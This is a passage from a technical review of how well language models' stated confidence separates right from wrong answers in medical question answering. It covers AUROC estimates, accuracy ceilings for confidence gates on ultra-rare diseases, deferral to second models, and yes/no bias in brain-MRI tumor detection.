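The MedXpertQA results are more precise because every model made at least 85 errors. Qwen3.7-Plus, the most accurate model there, is also the only one whose AUROC is clearly above chance, but at 0.614 its signal is weak. DeepSeek's AUROC of 0.408 is based on 118 errors and is 2.2 standard errors below 0.5. An uninformative signal would be that far from 0.5 about 3% of the time, but the chance that at least one of five such signals would be is about 13%. The result is strong evidence that DeepSeek's confidence is not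 useful on these questions, but only weak evidence that it tends to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

She and colleagues conclude that the failure on specialist-level questions replicates in all five models. All five did have low AUROCs on MedXpertQA, but only three had a good signal on MedQA to begin with. Kimi-K2.6 was near chance on all three benchmarks, and its AUROC was slightly higher on MedXpertQA than on MedQA.

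Across the five models, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC is −0.05 on MedQA, 0.01 on MMLU-Pro and 0.53 on MedXpertQA. Five models are too few to estimate any of these correlations reliably. Their MedQA accuracies also span only nine points, so a trend like the one among Omar's twelve models could easily not show up.

Models with more parameters did not give more useful confidence either. The two largest models, DeepSeek and Kimi, have the two lowest AUROCs on every benchmark. Each model comes from a different developer, so either size or differences in training could explain this.

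In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) had GPT models choose between Alzheimer-type decline and depression in synthetic cases. Here too, newer or nominally stronger models were not necessarily better than the small model gpt-4.1-nano, which had an AUROC of 0.876. This was a pilot, and that AUROC is based on only seven errors in 108 answers. Those errors are not independent because each case appeared three times with different prompts.

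### High scores on general-knowledge questions

Recent models can score much higher outside medicine. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 100 trivia questions with short free-text answers from the TriviaQA dataset. Each model stated its answer and confidence in one reply. After excluding one disputed question, the researchers found an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Claude.

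These values are far above chance, but DeepSeek made only nine errors and Claude eight. If one of DeepSeek's errors had ranked above all its right answers in confidence instead of below them all, its AUROC would have fallen by 1/9, or about 0.11.

The ranking of the two models also depended on the prompt. When a second call asked for the probability that the answer was right, Claude led with an AUROC of 0.959 against DeepSeek's 0.920. Two equivalent wordings of that prompt lowered Claude's AUROC to 0.927 and 0.909. Rewording also moved the confidence scores of 4% to 9% of the answers across a threshold of 0.8, depending on the model and the wording, although the answers had not changed.

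Asking each model the same question three more times worked less well than asking for its confidence, with AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.790. All three new answers matched the original wrong answer in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight. A strong model can consistently give the same wrong answer, and the agreement then makes that answer look safe.

The TriviaQA results don't show that confidence becomes more useful as models become more capable, because Meyer and colleagues tested no weak models. Kumaran's four models did far worse on general-knowledge questions, but they had to choose among options and state their confidence as a phrase. A model may also detect its own uncertainty more easily when recalling a name than when choosing among plausible diagnoses. Meyer and colleagues caution that calibration may transfer poorly to specialized domains.

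### GPT-6 Sol on examinations and diagnostic cases

Results are more encouraging for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, a model in use in autumn 2026, and they are based on many more wrong answers. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026), in *Jev in Medicine*, had the model state a probability for every answer option in three question sets. MetaMedQA is a modified MedQA that includes unanswerable questions. PubMedQA asks for the conclusion of a research abstract. DiagnosisArena consists of published cases, excluding those that language models solved easily.

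They ran the model with medium reasoning and with none. The last two columns describe a gate with a threshold of 0.9.

| Collection | Reasoning | Accuracy | AUROC | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMedQA (1,373 questions) | Medium | 82.7% | 0.801 | 93.2% | 85.9% |
| MetaMedQA | None | 80.7% | 0.818 | 86.7% | 86.5% |
| PubMedQA (500 questions) | Medium | 78.2% | 0.732 | 74.2% | 86.0% |
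| PubMedQA | None | 76.6% | 0.786 | 69.6% | 87.9% |
| DiagnosisArena (915 cases) | Medium | 82.4% | 0.768 | 71.1% | 91.1% |
| DiagnosisArena | None | 79.2% | 0.728 | 62.3% | 88.4% |

All six AUROCs are higher than GPT-4o's 0.70 on MedQA in the study by Bentegeac and colleagues. Each is based on more than 100 wrong answers, so the standard errors at chance (an AUROC of 0.5) are only about 0.02 to 0.03. Different questions and prompts could explain part of the gap. GPT-4o gave a single number, whereas GPT-6 Sol had to distribute probability over all the options, which may make it evaluate the alternatives.

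The two reasoning settings allow a cleaner comparison because the model and questions stay the same. Reasoning raised accuracy in all three collections but did not reliably improve the confidence signal. AUROC rose only on DiagnosisArena and fell slightly on the other two.

On DiagnosisArena, the gate cut the error rate from 17.6% to 8.9% by deferring 29% of the cases. Verbalized confidence can therefore help on cases chosen for their difficulty. But GPT-6 Sol answered 82% of all the cases correctly, so this result does not show how its confidence would perform on questions it mostly gets wrong.

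The same threshold helped little on MetaMedQA. With medium reasoning, GPT-6 Sol made 237 errors there and stated a probability of at least 0.9 for 180 of them. The gate deferred only 93 answers and lowered the error rate from 17.3% to 14.1%. About 148 of the 237 errors were on questions whose correct answer was "I don't know or cannot answer", an option the model rarely chose. The AUROC of 0.801 therefore partly reflects how GPT-6 Sol handles unanswerable questions, which ordinary examinations do not contain.

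*Decision and System One models in rheumatology* directly compared GPT-6 Sol with small models, and also had models state a probability for each option. For each of 52 case descriptions, the models chose among 5 to 18 candidate diagnoses, including the correct one. GPT-6 Sol with medium reasoning was right in 40 cases and had an AUROC of 0.872. Two small models that ran on a laptop did much worse. Gemma 4 12B was right in 21 cases, with an AUROC of 0.620, and Qwen3-8B was right in 16, with an AUROC of 0.570.

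These estimates are imprecise, and the 95% intervals for GPT-6 Sol (0.749 to 0.957) and Gemma (0.458 to 0.786) overlap. But the small models also had AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.61 on the 172 examination questions in the same study, where they got most answers right, so difficult cases alone do not explain their weak signal.

A threshold of 0.9 would have accepted 23 of GPT-6 Sol's 52 diagnoses, all of them correct. With so few accepted answers, the 95% interval for their accuracy still extends down to 85.7%.

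### Confidence at the top of the scale

A strong model may give nearly every answer the highest confidence available. Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering*, where models judged answers rather than answering exam questions. In 18 comparisons, three researchers with experience of AI in healthcare chose the better of two responses to questions about a patient's record and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 then judged the same pairs.

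Both models gave a confidence of 5 in all 18 comparisons, while the researchers' average rating reached 5 in only three. Both models chose the same response as the researchers every time, so their high confidence was not misplaced. But because their confidence never varied, no threshold could single out a comparison for review. Since neither model made an error, this test can't show whether their confidence would have fallen on harder comparisons.

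Saturation becomes dangerous when the model does make errors. An error at the top of the scale can at best tie with a right answer, which earns half a point in the AUROC. If a share $h$ of the errors has the highest confidence, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC}\le 1-\frac{h}{2}$$

and even the strictest gate lets all of those errors through. With 60% of the errors at the top, the AUROC cannot exceed 0.70. Gemma 4 31B, with its near-constant 100 on MMLU-Pro, came close to the worst case, since about half of its answers there were wrong.

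Older models also cluster their confidence ratings near the top of the scale. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, xAI's Grok gave 69.2% of its answers a confidence of 10 out of 10, while GPT-4o mini gave 84.0% of its answers a 9. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was at most 0.124. High confidence is more often justified in a stronger model, which makes its confident errors rarer and harder to find.

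GPT-6 Sol's results suggest that a finer scale can preserve some information near the top. On MetaMedQA, its average stated probability was 0.973, so a threshold of 0.9 accepted almost every answer. But when Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho accepted only the 52.8% of answers with the highest probabilities, 94.2% of them were correct. Differences above 0.9 therefore helped separate right answers from wrong ones, and a five-point scale would probably have hidden them. Using them requires setting the threshold well above 0.9 and deferring nearly half of the questions.

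### Too few errors to measure

A very accurate model gives few wrong answers, which limits how precisely one can estimate AUROC. When the true AUROC is 0.5 (chance), reducing the standard error to 0.04 takes about 52 wrong answers.

GPT-6 Sol made one error on the 172 rheumatology examination questions. With one error, AUROC is the share of right answers given with higher confidence than that error, and for an uninformative signal any value from 0 to 1 is about equally likely. The researchers were right not to calculate it. At the same error rate, the model would have to answer about 9,000 questions to make 52 errors, several times as many as the MedXpertQA text test contains.

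The benefit of a gate is just as hard to show. A threshold of 0.9 accepted 170 of the 172 answers, all correct (95% interval for accuracy, 97.8% to 100%). Without a gate, accuracy was 99.4% (95% interval, 96.8% to 99.9%). The gate may have caught the one error, but these results don't show whether a gate is needed.

Harder questions would produce more errors, as the 52 case descriptions did, but an AUROC measured on those questions cannot replace the missing AUROC for routine questions.

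The few errors that remain may also be mistakes in the answer key. GPT-6 Sol's one error was on a question from the 2011–2012 examination about the most effective way to prevent hip fractures. The keyed answer is physical activity, but GPT-6 Sol and several other models chose bisphosphonates, a class of bone-protecting drugs. The researchers suggest the key may no longer reflect current practice.

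Meyer and colleagues measured how common such problems were in their TriviaQA sample. Automatic scoring marked 14 of DeepSeek's answers wrong. The researchers checked these by hand and found that four were right and that a fifth belonged to the question they excluded as disputed. For Claude, the same check removed four of 12 apparent errors. They did not check the answers marked right, so some of those may be wrong.

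A correct answer that the key marks wrong will usually have high confidence, so it looks exactly like a confident error. Suppose the five doubtful DeepSeek answers had the same distribution of confidence as its right answers. Each would then contribute about 0.5 to the AUROC instead of the 0.956 of the genuine errors, and the value for all 14 would be

$$\frac{9\times0.956+5\times0.5}{14}\approx0.79$$

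A few wrong labels could make an excellent confidence signal look mediocre. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's AUROC of 0.542 on MedQA depends on just eight answers marked as errors. If the answer key is wrong for several of them, the model's confidence could be considerably better than it appears. Checking the eight by hand would take little work.

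## When too few answers are correct for any threshold to work

A confidence threshold selects from the answers a model has already given. If few of them are correct, then even with a perfect confidence signal, the threshold can accept only those few without also accepting errors. This limit depends on the share of answers that are correct, so one can calculate it before measuring confidence.

### The ceiling

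Suppose a model answers $n$ cases with base accuracy $p$, and the gate accepts a share $c$ of them. The accepted set has $cn$ answers. The number of correct answers in it cannot exceed $cn$, and it cannot exceed $pn$, the number of correct answers the model gave in total. Dividing both limits by $cn$ gives

$$\text{selective accuracy}\le\min\left(1,\frac{p}{c}\right)$$

If a fraction $p$ of the model's answers are correct, a perfect signal could accept only correct answers until coverage reaches $p$. Every further answer it accepts is wrong, so requiring an accuracy of $t$ among accepted answers limits coverage to $p/t$.

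Qwen2.5-32B answered 74 of 500 MedXpertQA questions correctly (14.8%). If 90% of the accepted answers must be correct, coverage cannot exceed about 16% (0.148/0.9), or 82 questions, made up of the 74 right answers and 8 wrong ones. At least 418 questions must be deferred, whatever signal is used to choose them.

The maximum coverage at 90% accuracy rises when a model answers more questions correctly. In the test by She and colleagues, retrieval raised the same model's accuracy to 26.0%, which raises the maximum to 29%. For Qwen3.7-Plus, which answered 57.5% of a smaller MedXpertQA sample correctly, the maximum is 64%.

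*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) calls this ceiling the perfect-ordering upper bound and analyses why real gates fall below it. A simulation in *Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know* (2023) ranked every correct prediction ahead of every incorrect one and reached the bound exactly at several accuracy levels. An uninformative signal gives a selective accuracy of about $p$ at any coverage. Useful gates fall between the two, and part of their shortfall from the bound is what Rabanser and Papernot call ranking error, the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong cases. A better confidence signal reduces ranking error but does not change the ceiling.

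Qwen2.5-32B answers 74 MedXpertQA questions correctly, so at 10% coverage, which accepts 50 answers, a perfect confidence signal would reach 100% accuracy. Because the model's own signal discriminates at near chance, only about 15% of the accepted answers would be correct. A better signal could in principle fix that. On very rare diseases, however, several models get too few answers right for any threshold to work.

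### Ultra-rare diseases

In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) drew 2,000 patient records at random from a public collection of 10,374. Each record lists the patient's findings, such as seizures or short stature, in standard terms, and the confirmed diagnosis. The researchers grouped the records by how common the disease is. In 939 of them the disease was ultra-rare, affecting fewer than about one person in 100,000. Each model saw only the findings and returned up to five ranked diagnoses in free text, with a confidence for each.

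The eight small open models ranked the right disease first in 0.7% to 4.6% of the ultra-rare cases, while most of them did so in 33% to 41% of cases involving less rare diseases. The table shows four of the eight and three configurations of the much larger DeepSeek-V4. The last column is an optimistic estimate because the comparison behind it broke ties in the model's favour.

| Model | Right disease first, less rare | Right disease first, ultra-rare | Ceiling at 10% coverage | Accuracy at 10% coverage, own confidence |
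|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 36.5% | 1.7% | 17% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 40.5% | 4.2% | 42% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40.6% | 4.3% | 43% | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.2% | 4.6% | 46% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.5% | 15.8% | 100% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, no reasoning | 48.2% | 18.6% | 100% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning | 49.5% | 22.4% | 100% | 79% |

Good discrimination does not make the accepted answers reliable when few answers are correct. On ultra-rare cases, the verbalized confidence of Qwen2.5-VL-32B had an AUROC of 0.905 (under a slightly looser rule for matching disease names), compared with 0.70 for GPT-4o on MedQA. But the model put the right disease first in only about 39 of the 901 ultra-rare cases it completed. A gate that accepts a tenth of the cases accepts 90, so even if these include all the correct diagnoses, at most 43% of the accepted diagnoses can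 be right.

In practice the model did worse than that, because 140 cases shared its highest confidence value and the gate had to accept or defer them together. Only 22 of those 140 diagnoses were right. The gate accepted 56% of all the right diagnoses and 14% of all the wrong ones. GPT-4o's gate on MedQA accepted 26% of the wrong answers, yet about 95% of the answers it accepted were correct, because GPT-4o had answered 89% of all the questions correctly.

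Llama-3.1-8B had a low accuracy ceiling, and its confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.509). Accepting 2% to 3% of cases raises the ceiling to 100% but doesn't improve the signal, and only about 11% of the diagnoses the model was most confident in were right.

Recalibration helps with neither. Qwen2.5-VL-32B's ECE rose from 0.42 on the less rare diseases to 0.73 on the ultra-rare ones. Rescaling could lower its stated confidence to match its accuracy, but would not add any correct diagnoses. A certified threshold would select from the same diagnoses, so it would be limited by how few of them are correct. Average token probability would have been a worse signal than verbalized confidence for this model, with an AUROC of only 0.36 on the ultra-rare cases.

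Medical training slightly raised the highest accuracy a threshold could reach. A target of 50% accuracy at 10% coverage requires a base accuracy of at least 5%. Of five medically trained models, two exceeded this, at 6.7% and 7.6%, and the other three scored between 3.6% and 4.2%.

### How firm the low accuracies are

The program that matched each free-text diagnosis to a disease catalogue may have missed correct answers given under unfamiliar names. When Jiang and colleagues tested it on synonyms it had not seen, it found the right entry for 39.6% of the ultra-rare names and 49.9% of the less rare ones. If every such miss had hidden a correct answer, Llama's accuracy would be 11.6% instead of 4.6%, which Jiang and colleagues note is still less than half that of a specialized search tool. However, the higher accuracy would raise Llama's ceiling at 10% coverage from 46% to 100%.

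That correction is deliberately extreme. The researchers also credited a model if any of its five diagnoses matched the right disease or an unambiguous alias, and the small models still reached only 2% to 8%. Accepting aliases added almost nothing beyond the gain from the longer list, so the low accuracies are probably mostly real.

The small models' low accuracy on ultra-rare diseases is better supported than the size of their accuracy gap between ultra-rare and less rare diseases. Neurofibromatosis type 1 alone accounts for about a third of the less rare cases in the full collection. When every disease counts equally, the models' accuracy on less rare diseases drops from about 40% to about 10%, while their accuracy on ultra-rare diseases stays between 1.3% and 4.9%.

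A hospital doesn't know how rare a patient's disease is before diagnosing it. A model could pass the test comfortably on all patients together and still have a ceiling below 50% for those with the rarest diseases.

### What changes with a stronger model

The DeepSeek-V4 configurations ranked the correct disease first often enough to make a 10% gate feasible. Selecting cases by the models' verbalized confidence raised accuracy from 16–22% over all ultra-rare cases to 69–79% among the accepted ones. Verbalized confidence can therefore be useful even when overall accuracy is low.

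Jiang and colleagues compared this with an external gate built on a search tool that matches a patient's findings against curated disease profiles. The system keeps the language model's first diagnosis if it is among the tool's top five, and otherwise substitutes the tool's first choice. It then accepts the 10% of cases in which the tool's first choice is furthest ahead of its second. For the small models in the table, 74% to 81% of accepted diagnoses were right. These rates are far above the models' ceilings, which is possible only because the system replaces most of their answers. For the three DeepSeek configurations, the external gate was ahead by an average of just 2.1 percentage points, and none of the three differences was clearly distinguishable from zero.

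Some caution about the result is warranted because all three configurations come from one developer, and only one of them still reaches 50% accuracy at 10% coverage with random tie-breaking. The reasoning configuration also returned no usable output for 90 of the 939 cases, and those 90 tended to be harder.

The search tool's accuracy is uncertain too. It ranked the right disease first in 25.6% of ultra-rare cases after the researchers removed evidence that came solely from the patient's own case report. But one curator account created 98.7% of the patient records, and the same curator wrote many of the disease profiles. A stricter control, which probably also removes some genuine evidence, cut the tool's accuracy to 5.2%. That is just enough to pass the test for 50% accuracy at 10% coverage, but passing shows only that the target is possible, and the gate's actual accuracy was 12.3%.

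### The first diagnosis or the list

So far an answer has counted as correct only if the right disease came first. A clinician who reads the whole list may be satisfied if the right disease appears anywhere on it. The ceiling still applies, with $p$ now the share of cases in which the list contains the right disease. For a list of five, the ceiling rules out a target of 50% accuracy at 10% coverage for four of the eight small models, compared with all eight when the right disease had to come first.

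A single threshold also cannot be used to decide both whether the first diagnosis is right and whether the right diagnosis is on the list. If the right disease is listed but not first, the system should defer the case when the first diagnosis has to be right, but accept it when the disease only has to be listed. There can be many such cases. Exomiser, a tool that clinicians use to rank genes that might explain a patient's findings, put the right gene first in 13.3% of the ultra-rare cases and among the first five in 28%.

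One score with two thresholds could work if it ranked cases with the right answer first above those with it lower down, and those above cases without it. Real scores often fail to do this. Jiang and colleagues explain why by splitting the score of candidate $d$ for patient $x$ into two parts:

$$s(d\mid x)=b(x)+r(d\mid x)$$

Here $b(x)$ is a level shared by all of the patient's candidates, and $r(d\mid x)$ distinguishes one candidate from another. If a tool adds points for each matching finding, a patient with twenty recorded findings might have leading scores of 60 and 59, and a patient with five might have 15 and 8. The first patient passes a threshold on the top score more easily, even though the two leading candidates are almost tied. Subtracting the second score from the first removes $b(x)$, so the second patient passes a threshold on the margin more easily.

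Subtracting the second-highest score from the highest discards information about whether any candidate fits. Top scores of 15 and 8 give the same margin as 9 and 2, although the lower scores may mean that the right disease is missing from the catalogue.

For the first question, the choice of confidence signal can matter a lot, as results from Exomiser show. Jiang and colleagues ran it without genetic data, using only the patients' findings. Its top score could not single out the most confident tenth of the 939 ultra-rare cases, because 228 were tied at the maximum. Depending on how one broke the tie, between 0% and 4.3% of the selected answers were right. When the tenth with the largest margins was selected instead, 29.0% of the answers were right (95% interval 17.7% to 42.7%), compared with 13.3% overall. About seven in ten accepted answers were still wrong.

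The rare disease collection cannot test whether a score detects that the right answer is missing, because the right disease is always in the catalogue. Jiang and colleagues therefore used a system that searches 5,183 scientific abstracts for evidence on 300 claims, and hid a random quarter of the abstracts so that some claims had no relevant one left. The margin predicted whether the first result was relevant better than the top score did (AUROC 0.833 against 0.753), but was worse at predicting whether any relevant abstract remained (0.680 against 0.717).

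This pattern did not hold when the researchers matched disease names to a catalogue using a similarity score with a fixed scale. In that test, the top score did better on both questions. They also prove that no one can tell from unlabelled scores alone which of the two signals will work better, so a hospital has to test each decision on cases with known answers.

These tests used the scores of search systems, but language models appear to have a similar split. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) reports that ordinary answer confidence can indicate whether an attempted answer is right but not whether the question has a valid answer. On questions with false assumptions, trained signals taken from the models' output had AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.54. A probe of the internal activations recovered much of the missing information, and the models abstained better with two signals than with a threshold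 on one. The models had only 2 to 8 billion parameters, but GPT-6 Sol's confident errors on MetaMedQA's unanswerable questions are consistent with this finding.

### Passing deferred cases to another model

A second model can increase the number of questions answered correctly if it is right where the first is wrong. Zhang, Li and colleagues (*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, 2026) measured how often this happens in cancer care. They gave nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 1,586 decisions from American treatment guidelines and 419 from published cases of colorectal cancer. On 845 of the 2,005 items (42.1%), no model answered correctly.

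The best single model was right on 34.2% of the items. At least one model was right on 45.3% of the items with two models, 50.7% with three, and 57.9% with all nine. Zhang and colleagues did not measure confidence, but these figures limit how many items any system that chooses among the models' answers can get right. If 90% of the answers given must be correct, the best single model could answer at most 38% of the items, and an ideal selector with all nine models could answer at most 64%.

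A perfect gate would defer all of the best model's errors and nothing else. Minimax M2.7, the model that adds most to the best one, would answer about 17% of those deferred items correctly, compared with 31.5% of all the guideline items. The other eight models together solve only 36% of the best model's errors. The deferred cases are harder than average for every model, so a second model's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how it will do on them.

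Whether any model solved an item depended strongly on the kind of decision it required. Of the items that required sending a patient to another part of the same guideline, 77% were not solved by any model, compared with 22% of those that required choosing between parallel options. A designer could send the first kind to a clinician without consulting any confidence score.

The unsolved share of 42.1% probably overstates the models' limitations. Of the colorectal cases, 66% were unsolved, but the answer key for these cases was the treatment the patient had received, and published case reports favour unusual treatments. The 35.7% for guideline items is a better estimate. Two oncologists checked the answer key for 80 of the unsolved items and agreed it was wrong for only two, but just three of the 80 were colorectal cases.

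Strict grading may also partly explain why so few answers were correct. On 481 of the 845 items, the scoring program gave all nine answers partial credit. If 5% of those answers deserved full credit, and the grading mistakes were independent, about 37% of those items would have at least one correct answer. The true share is probably lower, because most of the partially credited answers had very little in common with the answer key. The models also had no access to search or other tools, which might have helped them answer guideline questions.

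Even when two systems complement each other, combining them requires a way to choose between their answers. In the rare-disease study, always choosing correctly between DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning and the search tool would have put the right disease first in 39.2% of ultra-rare cases, compared with 25.4% for the search tool alone. Jiang and colleagues trained a classifier to make that choice from the model's verbalized confidence, the tool's margin and the tool's ranking of the model's diagnosis, but it gained only 0.2 percentage points.

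## When confidence follows the answer given and not the case

On a yes-or-no question, a model may state higher confidence when it answers "yes" than when it answers "no", whether or not it is right. A confidence threshold then mostly accepts "yes" answers and defers "no" answers, so its usefulness depends on how often the model's "yes" answers are right in the patients being assessed. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues found this pattern in a study of brain scans.

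### Eight models and one question

The researchers tested eight open vision-language models, which process both images and text, on 3,888 single slices from brain MRI scans. They prompted each model to report whether each slice showed a tumor or gross abnormality and to state its confidence in the answer. Of the slices, 1,206 came from 150 patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumor, and 840 of those showed tumor or treatment-related change. The other 2,682 came from 100 healthy volunteers.

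The researchers then tried every threshold on the patients' slices, already knowing which answers were right. No threshold selected even a small set of answers with an error rate of 5% or less for any of the eight models. When an error rate of up to 10% was allowed, the best threshold kept 24.4% of the slices for Gemma-4-12B and at most 2.5% for every other model.

A shortage of correct answers does not explain this. Qwen3.6-27B was right on 66.3% of the patients' slices, so with a perfect confidence signal, about 70% of the slices could have been accepted, with errors in 5% of those.

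In the table, sensitivity is the share of slices with a lesion for which the model answered "yes", and specificity is the share of slices without a lesion for which it answered "no". The fourth column gives the share of "yes" answers that were right. The last two columns compare a confidence gate with a rule that ignores confidence, described below.

| Model | Sensitivity, patients | Specificity, volunteers | "Yes" answers right, patients | Coverage at 20% errors, confidence gate | Coverage at 20% errors, answer-only rule |
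|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 42% | 96% | 72% | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 20% | 71% | 78% | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4% | 84% | 85% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62% | 27% | 73% | 0 | 0 |
| MedGemma-4B | 42% | 73% | 84% | 0 | 35.2% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 62% | 53% | 83% | 48.3% | 51.9% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 64% | 63% | 77% | 2.5% | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 69% | 69% | 80% | 57.8% | 0 |

On the patients' slices, "yes" answers were wrong at least 14% of the time and "no" answers at least 54% of the time. Accepting every "yes" or every "no" therefore cannot meet a 5% error target. To meet it, confidence would have to separate right from wrong among answers of the same kind.

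An earlier audit of six of these models suggests there was little room for that. In *Confident but Unreliable*, Sabbaghziarani, Abavisani and Plis (2026) asked five kinds of question about the scans, including which side a lesion was on. Gemma-4-12B was the most accurate model, but it also had the highest average confidence on wrong answers, 0.968. It got 33% of its answers wrong. Practically all of its errors, and those of three other models, had a confidence of at least 0.8, so deferring answers below 0.8 would have caught almost none of these four models' errors.

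### Splitting the covariance in two

The sign of the covariance between confidence and correctness shows whether right answers have higher or lower average confidence than wrong ones. The covariance has two parts, one from the choice of answer and one from differences among answers of the same kind.

Let $\hat y$ be the model's answer, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". As before, $c$ stands for confidence and $z$ for correctness. The following quantities all refer to one population:

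- $q$ is the share of answers that are "yes".
- $\mu_1$ is the average confidence of "yes" answers, and $\mu_0$ that of "no" answers.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of "yes" answers that are right.
- NPV, the negative predictive value, is the share of "no" answers that are right.

The covariance is $\mathrm{Cov}(c,z)=E[cz]-E[c]\,E[z]$, where $E$ denotes an average. The averages of confidence and correctness are

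$$E[c]=q\mu_1+(1-q)\mu_0,\qquad E[z]=q\,\mathrm{PPV}+(1-q)\,\mathrm{NPV}$$

Among the "yes" answers alone, the average of $cz$ is $\mu_1\mathrm{PPV}+\mathrm{Cov}(c,z\mid\hat y=1)$, where the last term is the covariance within that group. The "no" answers have a matching expression. Weighting the two by $q$ and $1-q$, subtracting $E[c]\,E[z]$ and collecting terms gives

$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{Cov}(c,z)={}&q(1-q)(\mu_1-\mu_0)(\mathrm{PPV}-\mathrm{NPV})\\&+q\,\mathrm{Cov}(c,z\mid\hat y=1)+(1-q)\,\mathrm{Cov}(c,z\mid\hat y=0)\end{aligned}$$

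Sabbaghziarani and colleagues call the first line the answer term and the second line the within-answer terms. The answer term is positive when the answer with the higher average confidence is also right more often. The within-answer terms are positive when, for example, correct "yes" answers have higher average confidence than incorrect ones.

A model can therefore have a positive covariance even if its confidence doesn't indicate which of its "yes" answers are wrong. In the extreme case, confidence depends only on the answer, so a gate that accepts anything must accept either all the answers of the more confident kind or every answer.

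### Gemma-4-12B on patients and volunteers

Gemma-4-12B comes close to this extreme. Its average confidence was 0.969 for correct "yes" answers and 0.970 for incorrect ones. For "no" answers, the average was 0.905 whether they were correct or incorrect. The difference $\mu_1-\mu_0$ is thus about 0.065.

The other quantities follow from the model's sensitivity and specificity. Among the patients, it answered "yes" on 51.9% of the slices. Those answers were right 82.6% of the time and its "no" answers 44.3% of the time, so the answer term is

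$$0.519\times0.481\times0.065\times(0.826-0.443)\approx+0.006$$

Among the volunteers, it answered "yes" on 47.5% of the slices. Every "yes" was wrong and every "no" was right, so PPV is 0 and NPV is 1:

$$0.475\times0.525\times0.065\times(0-1)\approx-0.016$$

Both numbers are small because the two average confidences are close together, but a gate depends only on the order of the answers. Suppose every "yes" had a confidence of exactly 0.97 and every "no" exactly 0.905. Among the patients, there would be 517 right and 109 wrong answers at 0.97, and 257 right and 323 wrong ones at 0.905. The AUROC would be

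$$\frac{517\times323+\tfrac12(517\times109+257\times323)}{774\times432}\approx0.71$$

This AUROC is about the same as GPT-4o's on MedQA, although the simplified signal contains no information beyond the answer. Among the volunteers, its AUROC would be 0 because every wrong answer would have higher confidence than every right one. A threshold of 0.95 would accept 626 slices from patients, 83% of them answered correctly, and 1,274 slices from volunteers, all answered incorrectly.

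These calculations are only illustrative because the published confidence averages combine patients and volunteers. All the correct "yes" answers come from patients, but about 92% of the incorrect ones come from volunteers. Comparing the nearly equal averages of 0.969 and 0.970 therefore mostly means comparing patients with volunteers.

Among the patients alone, Gemma-4-12B's confidence did partly separate right "yes" answers from wrong ones. The gate with a 10% error limit accepted about 294 slices, with at most 29 errors. If these were all "yes" answers, the remaining 332 "yes" answers included at least 80 errors, or at least 24%. This separation was enough to meet a 10% error limit but not a 5% one.

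### How the population changes the gate

On the volunteers, every "yes" answer is wrong and every "no" answer is right, so the within-answer terms are zero for any model. The sign of the correlation between confidence and correctness therefore depends only on which answer has the higher average confidence. For Gemma-4-12B the correlation was −0.821, which means that its "yes" answers had higher average confidence than its "no" answers.

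The correlations had opposite signs in the two groups for all eight models, though they were close to zero for MedGemma-4B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The answer term predicts this reversal if the answer a model gives more confidently is the same in both groups, because "yes" was right more often than "no" among the patients. An approximate decomposition agreed with this explanation for three of the four models with detailed confidence averages. For InternVL2.5-8B, a small within-answer signal worked against it.

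A hospital that tested its gate only on healthy people could choose a dangerous model, because a program that always answered "no" would get a perfect score on them. Without any deferral, InternVL2.5-8B made errors on 4.3% of the healthy volunteers' slices, which met the 5% target, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B made errors on 16.3%, which met the 20% target. But InternVL2.5-8B missed 58% of the patients' slices with lesions, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B missed 96%.

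The two groups also differed in scanners and image preparation. To isolate the effect of the share of lesions, Sabbaghziarani and colleagues reweighted the patients' slices while keeping each model's sensitivity and specificity fixed. The table applies this reweighting to Gemma-4-12B, with a pooled confidence difference of 0.065 in every row.

| Group | Slices with a lesion | "Yes" answers wrong | "No" answers wrong | Answer term |
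|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients, as sampled | 70% | 17% | 56% | +0.006 |
| Patients, reweighted | 10% | 81% | 6% | −0.011 |
| Healthy volunteers | 0% | 100% | 0% | −0.016 |

Where one slice in ten has a lesion, a gate that favors the model's "yes" answers would accept mostly errors and defer mostly correct answers. The point at which the answer term changes sign can be calculated. If $\pi$ is the share of slices with a lesion, $s$ the sensitivity and $t$ the specificity, PPV equals NPV when

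$$\left(\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\right)^2=\frac{t(1-t)}{s(1-s)}$$

For Gemma-4-12B this gives $\pi\approx0.48$, and the researchers found values near one half for all four models they checked. Lesions are usually rarer than that in people scanned for other reasons, so a gate that works in a cancer clinic may fail for them. The reweighting does not test this directly, because it applies to whole groups of answers and not to a threshold carried from one clinic to another. Sensitivity may also change if lesions in the new population are smaller. The gate therefore needs local validation, which a later section covers.

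### A rule that ignores confidence

If a confidence threshold mostly selects one kind of answer, a designer can select that answer directly. The answer-only rule accepts all "yes" answers, all "no" answers or every answer, whichever gives the largest coverage within the error limit. At a limit of 20%, this rule accepted more of the patients' slices than any confidence threshold did for two models, MedGemma-4B and Gemma-4-12B. For both, it accepted every "tumor" answer.

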